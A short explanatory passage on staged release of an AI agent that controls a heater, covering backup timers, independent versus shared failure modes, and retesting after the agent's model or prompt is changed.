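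Limited release should begin only if a failure would be tolerable. Suppose the agent leaves the heater on in 1% of departures and a separate timer fails to cut the power one time in a thousand. If those failures are independent, the heater stays on about once in 100,000 departures. They are not independent if the timer relies on the same plug or wireless network as the agent.

If the company repairs the agent by changing its model, prompt or control program, earlier measurements of the plug's electrical behaviour may still apply, but the count of successful agent trials starts again from zero. The company can add the old failure to its simulator as a permanent test. It should also test the repaired agent on new cases, because a repair should at least fix the case that prompted it.
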